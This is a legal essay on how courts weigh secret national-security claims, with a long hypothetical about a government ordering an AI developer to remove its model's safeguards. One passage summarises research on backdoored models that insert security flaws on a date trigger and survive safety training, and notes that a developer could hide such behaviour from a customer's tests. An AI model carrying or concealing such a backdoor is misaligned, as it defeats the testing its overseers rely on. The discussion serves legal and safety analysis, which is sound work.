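Indian judges have often accepted government documents in a sealed cover, which means the judge reads them but the other side cannot. In January 2022 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting took MediaOne, a news channel in Kerala, off the air because the Home Ministry had denied it security clearance. The government would not tell the channel's owner, Madhyamam Broadcasting, why it had denied clearance. The Kerala High Court read the sealed file and upheld the decision, although its judges admitted they could not tell from the file how serious the problem was.

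The Indian Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Madhyamam Broadcasting Limited v Union of India* (2023). It held that a claimant must first show that the procedure was unfair. The government must then produce material from which a reasonable, prudent person could conclude that national security requires secrecy. If the government passes that test, the court asks whether the secrecy is proportionate, including whether a less restrictive procedure would protect the same interest.

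The government's case was weak at each stage. Its file cited the channel's criticism of official policies and its shareholders' alleged links to Jamaat-e-Islami Hind, an Islamic organisation that the government had not banned. Much of the information was already public. The judges wrote that the government could not make security claims "out of thin air", and ordered it to renew the channel's permission within four weeks.

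They also held that courts should not accept a sealed cover if a less restrictive procedure would work. The government should normally claim public interest immunity instead, which prevents both sides from using any document that stays secret. The court can appoint a lawyer, much like a British special advocate, to argue for disclosure. The judge must give reasons and consider releasing an edited version or a summary.

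### Comparing the tests

India's Home Ministry might have met the evidential threshold that Lord Fraser set in the GCHQ case, since its officials may sincerely have believed that MediaOne's owners were dangerous. The ministry lost because its material did not support that belief. Lord Scarman's approach in GCHQ was closer to the Indian test because he also asked whether a reasonable minister could have held the same opinion.

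Thatcher's government would have faced a harder case under the Indian approach, because it would have had to show that no fairer option than silence would have protected GCHQ. One such option was a short consultation, possibly with a temporary promise from the unions not to strike. The Law Lords never had to consider that question. India's Supreme Court had drawn on the GCHQ case in 2014, when it ruled that the government could withhold its security reasons from an airport services firm. *Madhyamam* therefore moved Indian law some way from the British approach.

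Under structured tests like these, judges must weigh things they cannot fully know. Lord Reed's point in *U3* about the limits of a court's knowledge applies here too, and no secret file can show what would have happened under a milder measure that nobody tried. A judge who must still strike a balance may simply accept the government's account, or may overrule it without understanding the danger.

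The objection is much weaker when the answer does not depend on secret intelligence. The German judges could read the police laws, and the Indian judges could see that much of the file was public. The objection is stronger when a judge has to decide whether a threat is serious enough. After *La Quadrature du Net*, France's highest administrative court accepted in April 2021 that the threat to the country justified keeping everyone's data, and told the government to reassess the threat regularly. The exception could therefore continue indefinitely if the threat does. Rojszczak criticises the French court's position in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*.

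A government can also refuse to provide the facts. In 2021 journalists reported that Indian politicians, activists and reporters were possible targets of Pegasus, phone spyware that its Israeli maker says it sells only to governments. India's government would not tell the Supreme Court whether it had used Pegasus, and offered to appoint its own experts to investigate. On 27 October 2021 the judges rejected that offer and appointed three technical experts, supervised by a retired judge. They accepted that some information had to stay secret, but wrote that the state does not get a "free pass" whenever it mentions national security.

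In August 2022 the Chief Justice announced that the experts had found malicious software on five of the 29 phones they examined, but could not establish that it was Pegasus. He added that the government had not cooperated. The experts could still look for traces on the phones. If an agency used an AI model on its own computers to analyse intercepted messages, the analysis would leave no trace on the targets' phones, and the experts would depend on the agency for access to those computers.

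## How would a court test a security claim about a frontier AI system?

Suppose a government secretly orders a frontier AI developer to supply its best model without the safeguards that make it refuse some requests, and to tell nobody. An intelligence agency wants to run the model on phone, travel and bank records it already holds on millions of the country's own citizens. When the developer goes to court, a senior official swears that a hostile state has recruited agents inside the country, that analysts cannot search the records fast enough, and that the ordinary model refuses too many of their requests.

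This order is hypothetical. The citizens who appear in the records would probably never learn of it, but the developer knows about it and has standing to challenge it, so a court would have to decide how much of the official's statement to accept.

### Five questions for the government

No court has adopted a single test for security claims about AI. The five questions in the table synthesize the case law since 1984, and only some judges would ask all of them.

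| | Lord Fraser in 1984 | British judges now | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Courts applying full proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the power exist and reach this act? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was security the real ground? | Once the claimant shows unfairness | Yes | Yes | Yes, on free speech | Sometimes |
| Is there a factual basis? | Not as a separate question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
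| Does the measure fit the risk? | No | If a human right or statute requires it | Yes | As the statute requires | Yes |
| Was the process fair? | Yes, but security can outweigh fairness | Yes, partly in closed hearings | Yes, normally before the decision | Yes, but a later hearing can be enough | Yes |

Judges decide for themselves whether a legal power exists and covers the act in dispute. In the House of Lords, Lord Fraser accepted that they do so even for the royal prerogative. He cited a 1920 case about De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London, which the government had taken over during the First World War. The Law Lords held in that case that ministers could not use the prerogative to avoid paying compensation when a statute already governed the requisition.

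Courts differ more over whether security was the real reason for the government's action. The US Supreme Court asked only for a plausible security reason in *Trump v. Hawaii*, but some lower courts have examined the government's motives more closely. Just Security notes that district judges permanently blocked executive orders that used security clearances and contracting bans to punish law firms for representing the president's adversaries. But in a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, the Ninth Circuit found that the challenged executive order had a legitimate security basis and that stray hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points did not prove retaliation. Judge Lin distinguished that case from Anthropic's in the Northern District of California.

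Most judges also want some facts behind the claim. Lord Scarman cited another case from 1984, in which the government wanted to identify the source of a leak to the *Guardian*. The Law Lords disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough, but they all held that the government had to produce some.

The question that courts most often leave out is whether the measure fits the risk. Lord Fraser said it was not for judges to decide whether the union ban was "proper or fair or justifiable on its merits". British judges now ask whether a measure fits the risk if a human right is at stake. The two American procurement statutes used against Anthropic require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, which is a version of the same question.

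All these courts care about fair procedure, but they differ on when the government may depart from it. In 1977 the Court of Appeal in London refused to help Mark Hosenball, an American journalist facing deportation, because the Home Secretary had withheld the reasons on security grounds. Lin wanted a specific reason for skipping advance notice, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group would move its money before the government could freeze it.

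### The order before British judges

Under Lord Fraser's approach, the developer's best argument would be that the minister had no legal power to make the order. If she did have the power, she would not have to explain much unless the developer first showed that the process had been unfair. It could probably show unfairness if she had ordered it to hand over its main product without anyone first hearing its objections.

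The minister would then need a security reason for not consulting the company, and she might struggle to find one. Consulting the GCHQ unions could have provoked a strike, but officials had to approach the developer anyway and could have heard its objections in private. Winning on this point would not help the developer for long, because the minister could consult it briefly and issue the same order again. Lord Fraser would not have asked whether the order was excessive.

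Today the minister would probably use a national security notice, which a Judicial Commissioner must approve. The developer could argue that the general words of the Investigatory Powers Act do not cover an order to rebuild a model. If that failed, judges would accept the prediction about hostile agents in the official's statement as long as the evidence as a whole gave it a rational basis. But how often the model refuses analysts' requests is a question of fact, so they could ask for the figures.

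The developer is poorly placed to argue about privacy, because only a victim can bring a human rights claim and the main victims are the people in the records. The developer would have to rely on its own rights to property and freedom of expression, and on the Act's requirement that a notice be proportionate. This makes the commissioner's approval unusually important. An agency generally needs no new warrant to use a different model on data it already holds, so the commissioner may be the only judge who considers the plan before the analysis starts.

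Under the Court of Appeal's ruling on Palestine Action, judges would give the minister wide latitude to judge whether a milder measure would work. They would probably uphold the order if officials had considered keeping some of the safeguards and could explain why that was not enough. If nobody had considered that option, the developer would have a much better case. The UK Supreme Court may narrow or widen the minister's latitude when it decides the appeal.

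### The order before American judges

Both Anthropic rulings concerned the exclusion of a supplier, so their reasoning does not apply directly to an order that compels a company to supply. For such an order, the government would need a different statute, perhaps the Defense Production Act.

Lin interpreted the supply-chain statute in light of the danger Congress wanted to prevent. She cited the department's own 2012 instructions, which described a risk of sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A judge who read the Defense Production Act the same way would see a law about getting goods and services for national defence, and would probably hesitate to find that it lets the government have a model retrained. The judge would also check whether anyone had considered a narrower order and whether officials had written down their reasons before or after the decision.

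But this developer would find it harder than Anthropic did to prove pretext. No minister has insulted it on social media, and it has not campaigned against the government. The order could still take away its right to speak about a matter of public importance, and the government would have to justify that restriction separately.

The D.C. Circuit majority would probably accept the official's evidence more readily. Judge Katsas treated Claude's refusals of government requests as support for finding a security risk, and the official has sworn to the same kind of problem. Under Katsas's reasoning, the government could also act first and give notice afterwards if it had an urgent reason. However, § 4713 allows an agency to keep a product out of its systems by refusing contracts and subcontracts, but not to make the supplier build a different product.

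The government would therefore still need a legal power to compel. Frazier criticises reliance on a dictionary, but that approach might help the government find such a power in the Defense Production Act. A court that gave the Act's words "services" and "facilities" their widest ordinary meaning might conclude that they cover an AI model and the engineers who can retrain it.

### The order under full proportionality

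European and Indian judges would probably focus on what the agency planned to do with the model. Germany's Constitutional Court allows police to use the most intrusive automated analysis only to protect especially weighty interests from an identifiable danger. The hypothetical order covers everyone's records, although the official's statement concerns only a few recruited agents. It also has no end date and does not require a person to check the results before the agency acts on them.

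The Indian Supreme Court's approach would also require the government to justify the secrecy with more than a general statement that disclosure would harm security. The government would have to show, for example, why the developer could not tell a regulator or speak publicly after the investigation ended.

The order would probably fail as drafted, but the government could fix it by limiting the search to people with some link to the suspected agents, removing only the safeguards that obstruct that search, and setting an end date. The developer might have to rely on a national constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights, because the EU's privacy rulings of 2020 do not clearly apply when an agency analyses data it already holds.

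The government could lose under any of these approaches if it had no legal power to make the order. If a clear statute authorised the order, it would survive under Lord Fraser's approach and probably under the D.C. Circuit majority's. It would have a reasonable chance of surviving before British judges today, but would probably need changes to satisfy Lin or a court applying full proportionality.

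### Changing one fact

If the records belonged to foreigners abroad, the American government would be in a much stronger position. Congress has expressly authorised surveillance of such people, and they have little constitutional protection in American courts. The distinction matters less in European law. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the constitution protects foreigners in other countries from German intelligence surveillance, and the European Court of Human Rights has let people outside Britain complain about interception carried out in Britain. Targeting foreigners also would not help the government show that it may make a developer remove its safeguards, because the developer's argument about the limits of the statute would be the same whoever was in the data.

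A war would help the government on most questions. Judges would more readily accept that the danger was serious and that there was no time to consult or build a narrower version of the model. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it gave weight to the fighting then under way. But war does not automatically create a new power, as the steel case and the *Zamora* showed.

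Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations that allow the requisition of property. They must put the regulations before Parliament, and the regulations lapse within 30 days unless ministers make new ones. The public would therefore know that the power existed, though perhaps not that ministers had used it against an AI developer. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as property that ministers can requisition.

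Publishing the order would change the available evidence more than the law. Outside researchers could check whether the ordinary model refuses the requests that analysts need to make, and Parliament could question the minister. Citizens could sue without first proving that a secret programme existed. But British judges might defer more to a minister who had announced the decision to Parliament, as the government did with the F-35 exception.

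Secrecy can also stop a court from examining a decision at all, as the ban on review in § 3252 might have done if the government had not filed its record publicly. Quiet retaliation is also harder to prove, since much of Lin's evidence of retaliation came from posts that Trump and Hegseth chose to publish.

### When opacity is the risk

Governments usually have to prove a danger despite gaps in their knowledge, but with AI they can argue that a system is dangerous because they don't fully understand it. At the hearing in Anthropic's case, Judge Katsas told the company's lawyer that "you still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government. A developer cannot fully answer this concern, because it cannot explain everything its model does either.

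Opacity is a real concern, but it applies to every developer's models. If it were enough on its own, officials could take measures against any developer they chose. Judges should therefore ask what makes this model or developer more dangerous than the alternatives. In the invented case, an argument from opacity would even count against the government. Officials who cannot tell why a model refuses a request also cannot tell why it picked out one citizen from millions of records, and removing the safeguards would not make its reasoning easier to follow.

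A judge can easily check some claims about an AI system without understanding how the model reasons. The memo that justified Anthropic's designation warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that an installed model does not change on its own, so this part of the memo was wrong.

### Future models and old evidence

A court would find it harder to test a claim about a model that nobody has trained yet, such as the Department of War's later fear that Anthropic would corrupt a future version of Claude. That fear has some scientific support. In 2024 researchers from Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer could in principle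 hide something similar from a customer's tests.

This shows that sabotage is possible, but not that a particular company is likely to attempt it. Lin also pointed out that the department decides when to install a new version, so fear about future models did not justify acting without notice. The department's control over installation also affects whether a measure fits the risk. If the danger comes from new versions, officials could test each one before use and reject those that fail. A permanent ban would need a further reason, such as evidence that the tests could not detect the problem.

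Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, five weeks after Hegseth signed the designation and months before either court gave its final ruling. In the invented case, the official's refusal figures might be accurate when the minister signs the order but wrong by the hearing, because the developer has since released a model that refuses less.

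American judges normally assess a decision on the file that officials had at the time. This prevents the government from inventing better reasons later, but it can mean that a court rules on a model hardly anyone still uses. Britain's immigration commission can consider newer evidence, and a similar approach would suit orders with continuing effects. A judge could examine the original file to decide whether the minister acted honestly, then ask for current test results before letting the order continue. A British notice can last two years without renewal, and a claim about what the best available model will do could be out of date before then.

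### The developer knows more about the model

Judges defer to intelligence agencies partly because the agencies know things outsiders do not. With a commercial AI model, the developer often knows more. The department's official record in Lin's case contained nothing about how its staff tested Claude or how Anthropic delivered new versions. Lin relied on a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, for this background. The government complained that Anthropic should have sent the information to the department instead, but it also cited his statement in its argument.

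A developer's knowledge can also help the government. The D.C. Circuit majority said that Anthropic builds its values into Claude, quoting Amodei's description of training that gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic had described its training to explain how it made the model safer, and the judges used the description as evidence that the model might refuse military tasks. Other developers may now say less about how they train their models, which would leave courts with less evidence.

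Developers also have reasons to mislead a court. In the invented case, the company might exaggerate how difficult it would be to relax some safeguards and keep others. The company also does not know everything about how the agency uses its model. Anthropic, for example, can read neither the prompts sent to the military version of Claude nor the risk scores that a monitor assigns to them. A judge would therefore want evidence from the company about how it trained the model and from the agency about what happened when people used it.

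### What could serve as proof

Evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's behaviour, would be the most direct evidence for the official's claim about refusals. Suppose an independent tester gives the ordinary model 1,000 requests typical of the agency's work, and it refuses 12, all of which ask it to guess people's religion. The judge could then see that analysts have a problem, but that the minister does not need a model without any safeguards to solve it. The tester could also try a competitor's model and a version of the ordinary model changed only in how it handles those requests.

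The value of such a test depends on which requests are used. An agency could choose the ones most likely to produce refusals, and a developer could choose easy ones. The Department of War sensibly tested Claude with prompts that resembled real uses and compared the results with earlier baselines and human answers. But good results would not rule out hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the tester did not think of.

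Access logs record who used a model, what they asked and how it responded. They could show whether refusals delayed real investigations, or whether analysts used the model on people with no connection to the suspected agents. The agency would hold the logs, so a court would have to order it to preserve them before the hearing. If an agency deliberately switched off logging, a judge would have good reason to give less weight to its account of what the model did.

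A security-cleared expert could run the tests in private and explain the results to the judge and the special advocate, who is unlikely to know much about machine learning. India's Supreme Court used technical experts in the Pegasus case, but they depended on the government's cooperation. An expert on a frontier model would need access to the model and the agency's records. An independent expert may also be hard to find, since many people with the right knowledge have worked for the developer, a competitor or the government.

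Documents written before a decision are better evidence of its reasons than statements prepared for court. The Law Lords were lenient about this in 1984. Thatcher had given the GCHQ instruction orally, and they accepted documents as proof of it, including a letter written almost seven weeks later. Lord Fraser thought officials might have been expected to write down such an important instruction but had no duty to do so. Lin was much less forgiving about late records. She contrasted the Department of War's one business day of preparation with an earlier case in which an agency took six weeks to reconsider its decision. Dated test results would be particularly useful in an AI case because officials could not easily recreate them after the model had changed.

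The government's conduct is often the best evidence of whether it believes its own security claim, and outsiders can sometimes observe that conduct without seeing any secrets. After Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic in March, the government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to restore them. Five months later, it had not shown her that the suspension had caused any harm. The department's other designation kept Anthropic out of its supply chain throughout, which weakens this evidence. The evidence is more useful for judging the wider ban, which also covered agencies with no role in defence.

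In the hypothetical case, a judge might learn that the agency had kept using the ordinary model for a year without complaint, or that officials had offered to drop the order if the developer gave them a discount. Either fact would cast doubt on the official's statement. But continued use does not always show that a claim is false, because an agency may keep using an unsuitable tool until it finds a better one.

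### Expertise or responsibility?

How much weight a judge gives the official's statement depends partly on why courts defer. *Just Security* argues that courts should defer to an agency according to its expertise. On this view, the agency's judgment deserves a lot of weight on whether a hostile state has recruited agents, because its officers know the sources. It deserves less on whether the safeguards must be removed, because that depends on how the model behaves. The agency has no special knowledge of whether searching everybody's bank records is fair. If judges deferred on all three questions because the minister had mentioned security, deference would become what the paper calls "a labeling trick".

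The Anthropic litigation shows how complicated claims of expertise can be. Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. He said his office had taken over that role for AI after a reorganisation because of its "institutional and subject matter expertise", but his memo got basic facts about the technology wrong. In the D.C. Circuit, former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former defence secretary Leon Panetta supported Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. They had no access to the department's current intelligence, but they knew a good deal about military decisions or AI models.

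One argument for deference is that ministers are responsible for the result, whether or not they know more than judges. In his famous sentence in the *Zamora*, Lord Parker gave the decision to those "responsible for the national security" and did not mention expertise. Thayer's brief in the D.C. Circuit argued that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly, treating the balancing of risks from new technology as part of the secretary's responsibility.

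This argument is stronger when nobody has enough expertise. No general, engineer or judge can say with confidence how a new model will behave in a war that has not started, yet somebody has to decide whether to use it. It is reasonable to give that choice to someone whom voters or their representatives can remove. At the May hearing, Rao seemed sympathetic to the view that judges should not second-guess the department's risk assessments, while Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

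But the minister's responsibility justifies deference only on choices that belong to her, such as how much risk to accept. It does not make her factual claims more accurate or show that a statute gives her a power. It is also a weaker reason for deference when the order is secret, because voters cannot hold her responsible for an order they do not know about. A judge in the invented case could let her decide how seriously to take the threat from foreign agents and still ask for the test results behind the claim that the ordinary model refuses too much.
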